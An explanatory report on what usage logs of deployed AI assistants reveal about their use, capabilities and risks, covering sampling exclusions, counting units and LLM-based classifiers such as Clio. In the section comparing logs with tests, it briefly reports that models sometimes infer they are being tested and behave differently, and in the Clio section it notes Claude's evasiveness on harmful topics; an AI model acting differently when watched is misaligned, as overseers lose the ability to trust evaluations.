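# What Usage Logs of Deployed AI Assistants Can and Cannot Show About Capabilities and Risks

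## What usage telemetry is and what is inferred from it

Usage telemetry, also called usage logs, is the record that a company keeps of people's real interactions with an AI system it runs. It holds what people typed and what the system answered, and usually also timings, ratings, account details and the actions the system took in other software. According to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week to OpenAI's ChatGPT by July 2025. Companies and outside researchers use such records to argue about what people do with AI, how capable the models are, how they behave outside tests, and who is harmed. Getting from the logs to a conclusion about any of these takes several steps, and each step adds an assumption that somebody has to check by other means.

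Take an invented exchange. A tenant opens a chat assistant one evening, pastes in two pages of her tenancy agreement and asks whether her landlord may keep £400 of her deposit for repainting. The assistant runs a web search and replies that he may not, because faded paint after three years is ordinary wear. She asks for an email to send him, then for a shorter one. She presses the thumbs-up button and closes the window. The provider may now hold:

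- the full text, pasted agreement included, with a time on every message;
- the name and version of the model that replied;
- the search query and the pages that came back;
- how many seconds each reply took;
- the thumbs-up, attached to the last reply;
- the age of her account, her country, whether she pays, perhaps her age band;
- safety flags, meaning the scores that an automatic moderation tool gave each message for things like violence or self-harm.

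Collections vary in how much of this they include. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) provides an ID, the model's name, the text, a language tag and the moderation output for each conversation. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) adds times, country and state, browser details and a hashed IP address. When an assistant works on a task by itself for a while, the provider can also time how long it runs before it stops and count how often the user interrupts.

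No version of the record shows whether the tenant sent the email, or whether the landlord paid up.

### The units

A *turn* is one message and its reply, so the tenant's evening has three turns. A series of turns is a *conversation*. A *tool call* is one action that a model takes through software, such as the search in this example, running a command, or sending an email. A system with such tools is an *agent*, and a continuous period of work with one is a *session*. A *classifier* is a model, now often a language model with written instructions, that assigns a label to a turn or a conversation. A classifier that judges the AI's conduct is called a *grader*.

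Logs do not always record these units directly. Zhao and colleagues collected 2,713,695 separate turns and joined them into 1,054,528 conversations by matching earlier text, IP addresses and browser details. They relaxed the IP address rule where necessary because some users' addresses changed mid-conversation. Other firms' software sends requests to Claude through an API run by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Anthropic has no reliable way to join these requests into sessions, according to its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), so it analyses API tool calls one at a time.

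Even the word "turn" has different meanings in different sources. In that study, a turn of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs from the moment the agent starts working until it stops. In Anthropic's documentation for people who build agents, each cycle of model output and tool results is a turn, so a request that takes twenty cycles counts as at least twenty turns. SyFI TraceLab, a public collection of coding-agent records at the University of Washington, uses separate terms for the two levels. A "request" runs from the user's input to the agent's final response, and an "agent step" is one call to the model within it. Comparing two rates "per turn" therefore requires checking how each source defines a turn.

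### From one exchange to a claim

Analysts sample exchanges, label them, calculate rates from the labels, and use those rates to infer something about the model or the world. Suppose an analyst wants to know how often the assistant misinforms people about the law, and the tenant's conversation is part of the evidence.

To use the exchange, the analyst has to assume that it is what it looks like, but the tenant could be a journalist trying the assistant out. This problem already arises with agents. Anthropic could not determine whether the financial trades that Claude ordered through the API were executed, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts in its records were security tests.

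The analyst then samples the conversations and has to assume that the ones left out would not change the answer. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, excluded conversations with file attachments because the study's software could not yet process them. A sample like that would have missed the tenant's conversation if she had attached her agreement as a file instead of pasting it. This could matter for legal advice, since people with documents to attach may well have harder questions.

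Then a classifier labels what remains. Chatterji and colleagues sampled one message from each conversation and gave the classifier up to ten earlier messages as context. One of their schemes sorts messages into Asking (the user wants information or advice), Doing (the user wants a piece of output) and Expressing (neither). The tenant's opening question is Asking and her request for an email is Doing, so the label depends on which message is sampled. Another classifier marks whether a message is likely part of someone's paid work. The tenant's message looks private, but if she works for a housing charity and was handling a client's case, that label is wrong and nothing in the text would reveal it. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that many of their categories concern the user's intention, which they never observe, and that the classifier's label is roughly the guess a human reader would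 make. The analyst's own question is harder still, because a grader that marks false statements of law has to apply the law of the tenant's country correctly, and the conversation may not even mention the country.

To turn labels into a rate, the analyst has to choose a unit to count, such as turns or conversations. If the grader marks the assistant's first answer as false, then one of the tenant's three turns is bad, and so is her whole conversation. This choice affects published figures. Zheng and colleagues called a conversation unsafe if OpenAI's moderation tool flagged any message in it, which gave about 5% of conversations. Zhao and colleagues applied OpenAI's tool to a random subset of 1,000 examples from the same collection, counted by turn, and got 3.08% of user turns and 4.12% of chatbot turns. Some of that gap may be sampling noise, but the change of unit would be enough to produce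 a gap. The classifier's mistakes also affect the rate. Williams and colleagues say that their rates are the outputs of fixed measurement procedures, which they validated but which may be imperfect.

At this point the analyst has a finding such as "30 turns per 100,000, in this slice of traffic, in these months, received the label *false legal information*". To get from this to the conclusion people want, such as "the assistant gives bad legal advice" or "AI is misleading tenants", one has to assume that the slice represents the rest of the traffic, that those months represent the present, and that nothing outside the log explains the number. Chatterji and colleagues give an example of something outside the log that may explain a number. The share of ChatGPT messages asking for technical help fell from 12% to around 5% in a year. They suggest that programmers moved to coding agents and the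 API, which this log does not cover, rather than concluding that people stopped programming with AI.

### Four kinds of claim

People use such rates to support four kinds of claims, and the same log can provide good evidence for one kind and almost none for another.

Inferences about *what people do* are the closest to the data. If a tenant asks about a deposit, the question is in the text. Chatterji and colleagues report that 73% of consumer ChatGPT messages in June 2025 had nothing to do with work. Doubts about that figure concern the sample and the classifier, and both can be checked.

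Claims about *what the model can do* concern capability, meaning what it can do under suitable conditions, whether or not anyone asks for it. Claims about *what it tends to do* concern disposition, meaning how it usually acts in a given kind of situation. For example, hearing a neighbour play the trumpet well once shows that he can play. Never hearing him play after ten at night for a year doesn't show that he can't, though it is decent evidence about his habits, provided he was at home. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI, explaining that before a release, a lab needs to know both what a model can do and how it is likely to behave in real use.

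Usage logs can show that an AI assistant has a capability if someone checks a recorded success and confirms that it is genuine. They can rarely rule out a capability, because users may never have asked for a task that requires it.

Dispositions need counting, and the count has a trap in it. The overall rate $r$ of some behaviour is a sum over situations,

$$r = \sum_s p_s d_s,$$

where $p_s$ is the share of turns in which situation $s$ comes up and $d_s$ is how often the model shows the behaviour in that situation. The disposition is $d_s$. What an analyst reads off the log is usually $r$. Say that 2% of turns concern the law and the model gets the law wrong in 5% of those. Then $r$ from legal questions is 0.1%, or 100 turns in 100,000. If users lose interest and legal questions fall to 1% of turns, the rate halves to 50, and the model has not changed at all. Somebody will put that on a chart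 as an improvement.

*What harm results* concerns events after the conversation ends. If the advice was wrong for her country and the tenant withheld £400 of rent because of it, she may be in real trouble, but the log still ends with a thumbs-up. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of Claude conversations that may weaken users' control over their own beliefs and decisions, acknowledges that it looks at interactions in isolation and so cannot tell whether users acted on what the AI told them. Assessing the harm fully would also require knowing what the tenant would have done without the assistant, since she might have found the same bad advice on a forum.

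### How logs differ from tests and surveys

Most published evidence about AI models comes from tests. A *benchmark* is a set of questions with known answers, given to every model so that scores are comparable. In *red-teaming*, people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Both methods "can only test for issues we think to look for", as Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) put it in *Clio*, the paper on Anthropic's tool for sorting conversations into topics. Williams and colleagues add that test suites are often too narrow, that their prompts are a deliberately skewed sample of possible inputs, and that models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently.

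Logs avoid much of this. The tenant had a real problem and described it in her own words, in a prompt that no tester would have written quite the same way. But because nobody assigned her the task, the log lacks most of what makes a test result interpretable. Two deployed models get different questions, so a difference in their rates may come from who uses them. There is also usually no answer key, and thumbs ratings are a poor substitute. Chatterji and colleagues found that 86% of ratings were thumbs-up in a sample of roughly 60,000 rated ChatGPT replies, but the sample included only users who chose to rate a reply and then kept writing. The tenant gave her rating before she could have known whether the advice was good.

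Capability evaluations and usage logs can give figures that seem to conflict when they measure different things. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic found that only about one in a thousand Claude Code turns lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic points out that METR's figure measures how long a human would need, in an idealised setting without interruptions, while the Claude Code figure measures elapsed time.

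Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, and Chatterji and colleagues note reasons to expect bias in such self-reports. Informal evidence can be less accurate still. An article by Marc Zao-Sanders (2025), based on posts and articles he gathered online, ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. In the ChatGPT logs, 1.9% of messages dealt with relationships and personal reflection. I would not treat that as a complete refutation, because a share of messages is a poor guide to what matters to people. Someone who asks for forty recipes and confides once may care more about the confiding. Researchers can use surveys to ask people which uses mattered more and what happened afterward.

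### Where the practice comes from

Until 2023 outsiders had very little usage data because companies kept their logs private. University researchers then ran their own free chat services and published the conversations. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* appeared in September 2023, with a million conversations from a website where visitors could compare 25 models. *WildChat* followed in May 2024, with another million from people who had agreed to share their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. Researchers still use both, with growing caution. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS records as evaluation sessions, in which users probe and compare models, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes of apparently non-conversational traffic in the later WildChat data. Providers began publishing their own automated analyses in December 2024 with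 Anthropic's *Clio*, which covered a million Claude conversations and argued that the public collections capture only specific contexts. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT followed in September 2025. The data has since shifted towards agents, and one Anthropic report covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026.

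## Which conversations end up in the sample

A published figure such as "32% of ChatGPT messages concern work" describes only the messages that remain after others are excluded by the choice of company and product, users' privacy settings, and the researchers' own decisions. Studies differ in what they leave out, enough to make coding look like a minor use of AI in one source and a leading use in another.

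### From all AI use to one sample

Most studies draw on logs from a single provider. The marketing agency Graphite compared visits to the websites and apps of the largest assistants between July and September 2026, using traffic data from the firm Similarweb. According to *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, ChatGPT received 81.4% of the visits, Claude 6.8%, Google's Gemini 5%, DeepSeek 4%, Grok 1.9% and Perplexity 0.9%. Only 8.8% of visits came from the United States. The six shares add up to 100%, so the comparison leaves out Microsoft's Copilot, Meta's assistant and all use of models through other firms' software. By this count, ChatGPT's logs cover most visits to chat assistants but only part of AI use.

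Samples can also exclude some products and plans. OpenAI's main public statistics on ChatGPT, *Signals individual data* (2026), are updated regularly and cover the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals generally manage themselves. They leave out enterprise accounts, so they would miss the question from the tenant with the deposit dispute if she had used an account that her employer manages. They also leave out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI warns that, because of these exclusions, the data probably underrepresent business and technical use. Codex had more than 5 million weekly users by June 2026, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026). Its fastest-growing tasks among office workers were data analysis, research and producing documents such as reports and spreadsheets, so the missing work includes much more than programming.

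Business customers can sign zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not store their prompts and replies, so analysts never see them. OpenAI deletes ChatGPT's temporary chats after about a month and does not train on them, so a sample drawn from conversations available for training probably omits them too.

Chatterji and colleagues then removed users who had opted out of model training, users who gave their age as under 18, deleted conversations, and deactivated or banned accounts. They also excluded people who used ChatGPT without logging in, because their dataset held those messages only from March 2025. How much each exclusion matters depends on the question. Excluding banned accounts hardly changes the share of conversations about recipes, but it removes some of the people most likely to have misused the system, so the sample would be a poor basis for estimating how common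 misuse is. Excluding minors presumably lowers the share of conversations about homework. Excluding users who opted out of training may lower the share about paid work, because people who handle confidential documents have an obvious reason to opt out, and some of them use ChatGPT for their jobs.

Individual studies add their own filters. OpenAI's study of simulated deployment dropped conversations with file attachments. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), an OpenAI analysis of tasks that cross occupations, left out users without a stated department and role.

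Simple arithmetic gives the largest error that exclusions could cause. Suppose they remove a fraction $f$ of messages, and a share $r$ of the remaining messages concerns work. The sample contains no information about the removed messages, so the true share can lie anywhere between

$$(1-f)\,r \quad\text{and}\quad (1-f)\,r + f.$$

If $r$ is 27%, as in the ChatGPT study for June 2025, and $f$ is an invented 20%, the range is 21.6% to 41.6%. The low end assumes that the excluded people never use ChatGPT for work, and the high end assumes that they use it only for work, so the real error is probably much smaller. Some published totals still assume that the excluded users resemble the included ones. For example, Chatterji and colleagues counted all consumer messages exactly, at 2,627 million a day in June 2025, and multiplied that count by the sample's work share to get 716 million work messages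 a day.

### The main datasets

The ChatGPT study of September 2025 used about 1.1 million conversations. OpenAI has continued the work in Signals. The third version, published on 26 October 2026, uses a million messages for each month since July 2024.

Anthropic's Claude samples covered shorter periods. Its *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) compares Claude use in February 2026 with November 2025, and the February sample contains one million conversations from 5 to 12 February (PPC Land, 2026). A one-week sample can misrepresent uses that vary with the calendar. In Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of ChatGPT conversations in the United States, questions about schoolwork fall by half over the winter break. Anthropic (2026) also drew its November sample just before releasing Claude Opus 4.5, so the comparison with February mixes a change of model with any change in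 users. For its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), Anthropic moved to a higher sampling rate that shows hourly patterns and began reporting the API separately from its chat and Cowork products.

Microsoft's *It's About Time* (2025) covers 37.5 million conversations with the consumer version of Copilot. OpenRouter passes requests from many apps to models from many companies, and its *State of AI* (2025) counts tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The Rutgers researchers did not need a provider's cooperation because 73,852 people agreed to share a year of their ChatGPT conversations. Such a panel can include people who opted out of training and so never appear in OpenAI's samples, but people willing to show their chats to a university may differ from those who refuse.

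| Source | Who is in it | Period | Size | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | Logged-in users of consumer ChatGPT, without self-declared minors | May 2024 to June 2025 | About 1.1 million conversations | One message per conversation |
| OpenAI, Signals version 3.0 | Consumer ChatGPT accounts with a declared adult age | July 2024 to September 2026 | 1 million messages a month | Messages |
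| Anthropic, March 2026 | Users of Claude.ai and Anthropic's API | One week in February 2026 | 1 million conversations | Conversations |
| Microsoft | Users of consumer Copilot | January to September 2025 | 37.5 million conversations | Conversations |
| OpenRouter | Developers, and the users of their apps | Mostly the year to November 2025 | Over 100 trillion tokens | Tokens |
| Rutgers University | US adults who volunteered | July 2025 to June 2026 | 3.4 million conversations from 65,689 people | Conversations |
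| Zhao and colleagues (WildChat) | Visitors to a free research chatbot | 2023 to 2024 | About 1 million conversations | Turns and conversations |
| Zheng and colleagues (LMSYS-Chat-1M) | Visitors to a site for comparing models | 2023 | 1 million conversations | Conversations |

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M now serve mainly as a record of how people used chatbots in 2023 and early 2024.

### Coding and role-play in different sources

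Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming, and they contrast this with an earlier Anthropic study in which the figure was 33% of work-related Claude conversations. The Claude figure is a share of only those conversations that might involve an occupational task, whereas the ChatGPT figure is a share of all messages, including recipes, homework and small talk. Among ChatGPT's work-related messages, Technical Help made up 18% in July 2024 and just over 10% a year later. That category includes maths and data analysis as well as coding, so coding's share must have been lower. When only work-related use is compared, coding's share on Claude was therefore at least two or three times its share on ChatGPT, rather than eight times. Chatterji and colleagues think different types of users account for part of the gap.

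Coding's share of Claude usage depends on which Claude product the analyst samples. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that coding was prominent on Claude.ai and even more so in the API. In March 2026 it reported that coding tasks were continuing to move from Claude.ai to automated work through the API. Over the same three months, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of Claude.ai traffic. Some of the apparent increase in variety on Claude.ai may therefore come from programmers moving their work to the API.

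The measured share of role-play varies more widely between datasets. Games and role-play accounted for 0.4% of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study. In OpenRouter's data, role-play accounted for about half of the tokens processed by open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. Developers of role-play apps have reason to choose these models because they tend to restrict content less, and OpenRouter's figure leaves out traffic to proprietary models. Counting tokens rather than messages raises the share further.

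### Users, conversations, tokens and tool calls

Chat software usually resends the whole conversation with every new message, because the model keeps no memory of its own between requests. If each turn adds $t$ tokens, a conversation of $n$ turns makes the model process

$$t(1+2+\dots+n) = \frac{t\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. A three-turn conversation like the tenant's costs $6t$, and a role-play of a hundred turns costs $5{,}050t$. A count of conversations gives them equal weight. A count of tokens gives the role-play the weight of about 840 tenants.

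Counting agents' tool calls causes the same distortion. If a coding agent makes 200 tool calls per task, a customer-support agent makes 2, and each completes 1,000 tasks, coding accounts for 200,000 of the 202,000 calls, or 99%, but only half the tasks. At the same rates, if coding made up half of all tool calls, it would account for only about 1% of tasks. Converting one share into the other requires the number of calls per task, which Anthropic often lacks for its API traffic because it cannot reliably group requests into sessions.

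The right unit depends on the question. Tokens suit questions about computing costs, but users are the better unit for estimating how many people a problem could reach. Counting users instead of conversations can make a large difference. Rutgers University reports that health was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations, yet 49% of the people in the study had at least one conversation with health as a main or secondary subject. For politics, government and law, the figures are 7.8% and 47%. If an assistant gave bad medical advice, the share of conversations about health would greatly understate the share of people who might have received it.

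Analysts can also change the weights after sampling. For some of their results, Chatterji and colleagues drew up to six messages from each user, which stops the heaviest users from dominating. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports shares of users by primary language, assigning each active adult the language in which they wrote the most messages. Countries can serve as units too. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) describes an OpenAI analysis of 74 countries with data in every quarter. On average, the ten most common work activities made up 56.0% of a country's work messages in early 2025 and 51.1% in the third quarter of 2026. Keeping the list of countries fixed prevents new arrivals from shifting the result, but a simple average gives a small country as much influence as India.

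### What changed on ChatGPT between 2024 and 2026

OpenAI publishes Signals as charts and downloadable files. The journalist Luís Rijo went through all 24 files, and the figures below come from his article *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026), except for information-seeking, which comes from Search Engine Journal. A separate classifier labels whether a message concerns work, so the first row overlaps with all the others.

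| Share of consumer ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work-related | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Seeking information | 16.7% | 20.2% |
| Technical help | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |

These falling shares do not mean that people send fewer such messages. Technical help fell to about a third of its former share, so the number of these messages still rose if total traffic more than tripled. Traffic grew more than fivefold between July 2024 and July 2025, and visits to ChatGPT reached a record in September 2026. The 2025 study has direct counts for an earlier period, from June 2024 to June 2025. Work messages rose from 213 million to 716 million a day, but their share fell from 47% to 27% because non-work messages grew eightfold.

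Small changes deserve less attention because they may be noise. In August 2026, information-seeking overtook writing for the first time in the series, by 20.7% to 20.6%, but writing was ahead again in September. With a million messages, the August difference has a standard error of about 0.06 percentage points from random sampling alone, and OpenAI adds more noise to protect privacy.

The 2025 study and Signals differed from the start on the share of use that was for work, with 47% in the study for June 2024 and 51.6% in Signals for July 2024. That 4.6-point gap is almost as large as the 5.2-point difference between the study's 27% for June 2025 and Signals' 32.2% for September 2026, so comparing those two later figures can't show that work use has recovered.

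*ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) quotes OpenAI's notes for version 3.0 of Signals, in which the company confirms that Signals uses the same classifier prompts as the 2025 study. The wording of the prompts therefore does not explain the differences between their results, although a newer model following the same prompt could label some messages differently. The 2025 study picked conversations and then one message from each, so a forty-message conversation had the same chance of selection as a two-message one. OpenAI, describing an earlier version of Signals, says it samples uniformly over messages instead and that some shares differ as a result. The 2025 study also removed users who declared an age under 18 but could include those who declared no age, whereas Signals requires a declared age of at least 18. Rijo reports that version 3.0 raised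 the monthly sample from 300,000 messages to a million and restated earlier months.

Information-seeking offers a rough check on how much the unit explains. For mid-2025 the older study has it at 24% and Signals at 18.3%. Suppose conversations that look something up contain $L$ times as many messages as other conversations. If they make up a share $c$ of conversations, their share of messages is

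$$\frac{cL}{cL + 1 - c}.$$

With $c$ at 24%, the formula gives 18.3% when $L$ is about 0.71, which is plausible because people often look something up and leave. For July 2024, however, the figure is 14% in the older study and 16.7% in Signals, which requires an $L$ of about 1.23. Look-ups would have had to go from about a quarter longer than other conversations to almost a third shorter within a year. The difference in units therefore probably explains only part of the gap, and Search Engine Journal found no explanation in OpenAI's release or its data dictionary. Until OpenAI explains the gap, the safe comparison is between months within a single version of Signals, where the work share falls by 19.4 points.

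### New users or new habits

A falling work share could mean that people have changed what they do with ChatGPT, or that different people now send the messages. Suppose group $g$ sends a share $m_g$ of all messages, and a share $w_g$ of its messages concerns work. The overall work share is $W = \sum_g m_g w_g$, and its change between two dates splits exactly into

$$\Delta W = \sum_g \bar{w}_g\,\Delta m_g + \sum_g \bar{m}_g\,\Delta w_g,$$

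where a bar marks the average of the two dates. The sum with $\Delta m_g$ measures the change in who sends messages, and the sum with $\Delta w_g$ measures the change in what each group does.

ChatGPT's plans show how much the mix of senders can matter. Mikolaj's blog post *Ako Slováci používajú umelú inteligenciu?*, which uses OpenAI's files, puts the share of messages that were about work in September 2026 at 24.7% on the Free plan, 42.4% on Go, 50.8% on Plus and 68.1% on Pro. At these rates, if Free and Plus users each sent half of a service's messages, 37.8% of its messages would be about work. If Free users sent three quarters of the messages instead, the share would fall to 31.2% without anyone changing their habits.

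The senders on ChatGPT have indeed changed. Among users whose first names suggest a gender, Rijo found that people with typically feminine names sent 42.2% of messages in July 2024 and 51.8% in September 2026. The 18–24 age group went from 39.3% to 30.6%. Outsiders can test how much of a topic's decline such shifts explain, because OpenAI's files give the age mix within each topic. Bayes' rule turns this round to give the topic mix within each age group:

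$$P(\text{topic} \mid \text{age}) = \frac{P(\text{age} \mid \text{topic})\,P(\text{topic})}{P(\text{age})}.$$

If writing fell about as much within every age group as it did overall, the changing ages of users cannot be the main reason.

Chatterji and colleagues made this kind of comparison, grouping users by sign-up date. Later groups sent a larger share of non-work messages, but the share also rose within each group, and the earliest group's share stayed very close to that of all users. They conclude that changing use within groups, rather than the arrival of new users, explains most of the fall in the share of work-related messages up to June 2025.

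That evidence is good, but it does not show that individuals changed. If the programmers who joined in 2023 move to Codex while the home cooks who joined with them stay, the 2023 group's work share falls even though no one has changed how they use AI. A rough calculation suggests that Codex alone could not have caused the whole fall to September 2026. Raising the work share from 32.2% back to 51.6% would take about 40 additional work messages for every 100 messages in Signals. iXBT reports that ChatGPT has a weekly audience of 1.2 billion, so 5 million Codex users would each have to send nearly a hundred times as many messages as the average ChatGPT user. Codex has probably grown since June, and enterprise accounts are also missing, so departures may explain part of the fall. Measuring that part requires following the same people across products, including products their employers pay for.

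## How language models label and group conversations

Usage logs can contain too many conversations for people to read, so analysts have language models read them. Anthropic's Clio groups conversations by similarity and then has a model describe each group. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT had a model label each message using lists of categories written in advance. Grouping by similarity can reveal uses that analysts didn't think to look for, while a fixed list makes it easier to compare one month with the next.

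### Clio: finding the categories in the data

Tamkin and colleagues published Clio's prompts and most of its settings, so we can trace how Clio would process the tenant's conversation about her deposit. We invented the summary and group names below, but the steps are Clio's.

Clio first extracts attributes of each conversation, called facets. One facet is the number of turns, which ordinary code counts. For facets that require reading the conversation, Clio sends the transcript to a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, with a question such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The model has to answer in at most two sentences and leave out names. For the tenant's conversation, it might write that the user wants to know whether a landlord may deduct repainting costs from a deposit, and wants an email disputing the deduction. Clio groups conversations using only these summaries,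 so details they omit can't affect the grouping.

Next, an embedding model turns the summary into a list of 768 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so each summary becomes a point in space with similar requests nearby. The k-means algorithm then divides the points into $k$ groups. It starts with $k$ provisional centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups settle. This reduces the total squared distance

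$$\sum_i \lVert x_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2,$$

where $x_i$ is the point for conversation $i$ and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the centre of its group. The analyst chooses $k$. Anthropic keeps its values secret because they could help people work out how much coordinated abuse would go unnoticed.

Every conversation goes into exactly one group, even if it lies halfway between two. The tenant's conversation could go with disputes about deposits or with complaint emails, depending on which request the summary emphasises. Many conversations probably fall between groups like this, since Tamkin and colleagues describe their data as a continuous spread rather than well-separated clusters.

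A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then names each group. It reads 50 random summaries from inside the group and 50 from just outside, so that the name can reflect what distinguishes the group from its neighbours. The tenant's group might be named "Advise on rental deposits and disputes with landlords". To protect privacy, Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations.

A run can produce thousands of groups, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds their names and descriptions, sorts them into neighbourhoods of about 40, and has Claude propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. Claude then removes duplicates, places every group under the parent that fits best, and renames the parents to match what they now contain. With 1,000 groups at the bottom and 10 at the top, a three-level hierarchy has about 100 in the middle. The tenant's conversation might end up under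 "Help with housing and consumer rights" and, above that, "Provide legal information and draft legal documents". Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations this way costs about $49.

The analyst's initial question determines which conversations count as similar. If the analyst had asked about users' prompting style instead, Clio might have grouped the tenant with people who ask for a draft and then a shorter one, whatever the subject.

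### The ChatGPT study: fixing the categories in advance

Chatterji and colleagues used five classifiers, four running on GPT-5-mini and one on the larger GPT-5. All five also received earlier messages, because a message like "10 more" means nothing by itself.

- The work classifier answers 1 if the message seems likely to be related to work and 0 if not. Its prompt gives one example of each: "rewrite this HR complaint" and "does ice reduce pimples?"
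- The topic classifier chooses one of 24 labels, including "other" and "unclear", which the researchers merge into seven groups. If a conversation has several purposes, the model must choose the one most relevant to the last message.
- The intent classifier chooses between Asking, Doing and Expressing. The prompt explains the first two with examples and defines Expressing in one line, as neither of the others.
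- The work-activity classifier chooses from 332 activities in O*NET, a US government database of what jobs involve, or answers that the message is unclear. It also writes a one-sentence reason. The researchers then combine the activities into 41 broader ones.
- The interaction-quality classifier looks for signs of satisfaction in what the user writes next and answers Good, Bad or Unknown. OpenAI has not published this prompt.

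The examples in the topic prompt settle many borderline cases. The prompt lists "How do black holes work?" under tutoring (part of Practical Guidance) and "What is regenerative agriculture?" under specific information (part of Seeking Information). It classifies cleaning hardwood floors as Practical Guidance but cooking salmon as Seeking Information. Another team could reasonably have classified these examples differently. Tutoring makes up 10.2% of messages, so moving it to Seeking Information would have reduced Practical Guidance from about 29% of ChatGPT use to about 19%.

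### What each design misses

In another study titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) applied both designs to 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They labeled the conversations with OpenAI's 24 topics and also grouped each country's conversations by similarity. The grouping revealed uses that have no label of their own in OpenAI's list, such as religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan, and earning money online, which made up 5.7% of conversations in India and 5.9% in Pakistan. With a fixed list, such conversations have to go under the nearest existing label or under "other".

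Groups found in the data are harder to use for measuring how common a topic is, however, because one topic may be split across several groups. In Brazil, the largest health group held 9.2% of conversations, but the broader health theme held 17.3%. Quoting the first figure as the share of conversations about health would understate that share by nearly half. Several of Clio's groups may likewise describe the same behaviour, so the size of any one of them can understate how common that behaviour is.

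The absence of a group is also weak evidence that a use is absent. Religion appeared as a theme only in Nigeria and Pakistan, but one of the researchers read 100 Brazilian conversations from the Expressing category and found one in which the user had pasted in a scriptural verse and asked for an explanation. The method must have put conversations like this in groups with other names or left them unassigned, as it did with 5–9% of each country's conversations. The number of groups also depended partly on the researchers' judgment, as they chose where to stop merging by inspecting a tree diagram and aiming for about 50 topics per country.

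### Testing Clio

Clio's best-known accuracy figure, 94%, comes from a test on artificial conversations. Tamkin and colleagues wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude invent subcategories, write users' requests and continue the conversations, producing 19,476 transcripts in 15 languages. Clio summarised and grouped the transcripts without help. The researchers then gave it the 20 categories and had it assign each group to one. Random guessing would have been 5% accurate. Clio's accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

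Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 transcripts about harmful topics. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness, which also made the test transcripts worse, and partly to overlap between the categories.

The researchers supplied the categories, so the 94% measures how well Clio assigns conversations to existing categories. To check whether Clio could also create good categories, they compared its own with the true ones, but did not give a score. Most of Clio's categories were sensible, though it put a significant fraction of the questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

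The artificial transcripts were also probably easier to sort than real ones, because Claude wrote each from a single subcategory, whereas real users change the subject, paste in fragments and write things like "10 more". Staff therefore also checked some real conversations. They judged 93% of summaries accurate in a random sample of 100, and 98% in another 100 that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged. In a separate review of 5,904 group assignments, about 3% of the conversations in an average group did not clearly belong there. If the two kinds of error are independent, roughly $0.93 \times 0.97 \approx 90\%$ of ordinary conversations get both an accurate summary and a suitable group. That is accurate enough for describing the main subjects people bring to Claude, but less so for small categories, where a few misplaced conversations matter more.

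### Testing the ChatGPT classifiers

Nobody on the ChatGPT study read users' messages, so Chatterji and colleagues tested their classifiers on WildChat instead. Three annotators labelled 149 messages for most of the tasks, and two labelled 100 messages for work activity. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels and $p_e$ is the share that would match by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

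| Classifier | Two humans | Model and the humans' most common label (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Work or not | 0.66 | 0.83 (0.72–0.92) |
| Asking, Doing or Expressing | 0.60 | 0.74 (0.64–0.83) |
| Topic, in seven groups | 0.47 | 0.56 (0.46–0.65) |
| Work activity, 332 options | 0.37 | Not available with two annotators |
| Interaction quality | 0.20 | 0.14 (0.01–0.27) |

The paper's text gives the agreement between the two humans on work activity as 0.27 rather than 0.37. Both figures are low, partly because the options overlap. For a request to write a short story, one annotator could choose developing artistic content and another could choose writing material for artistic purposes.

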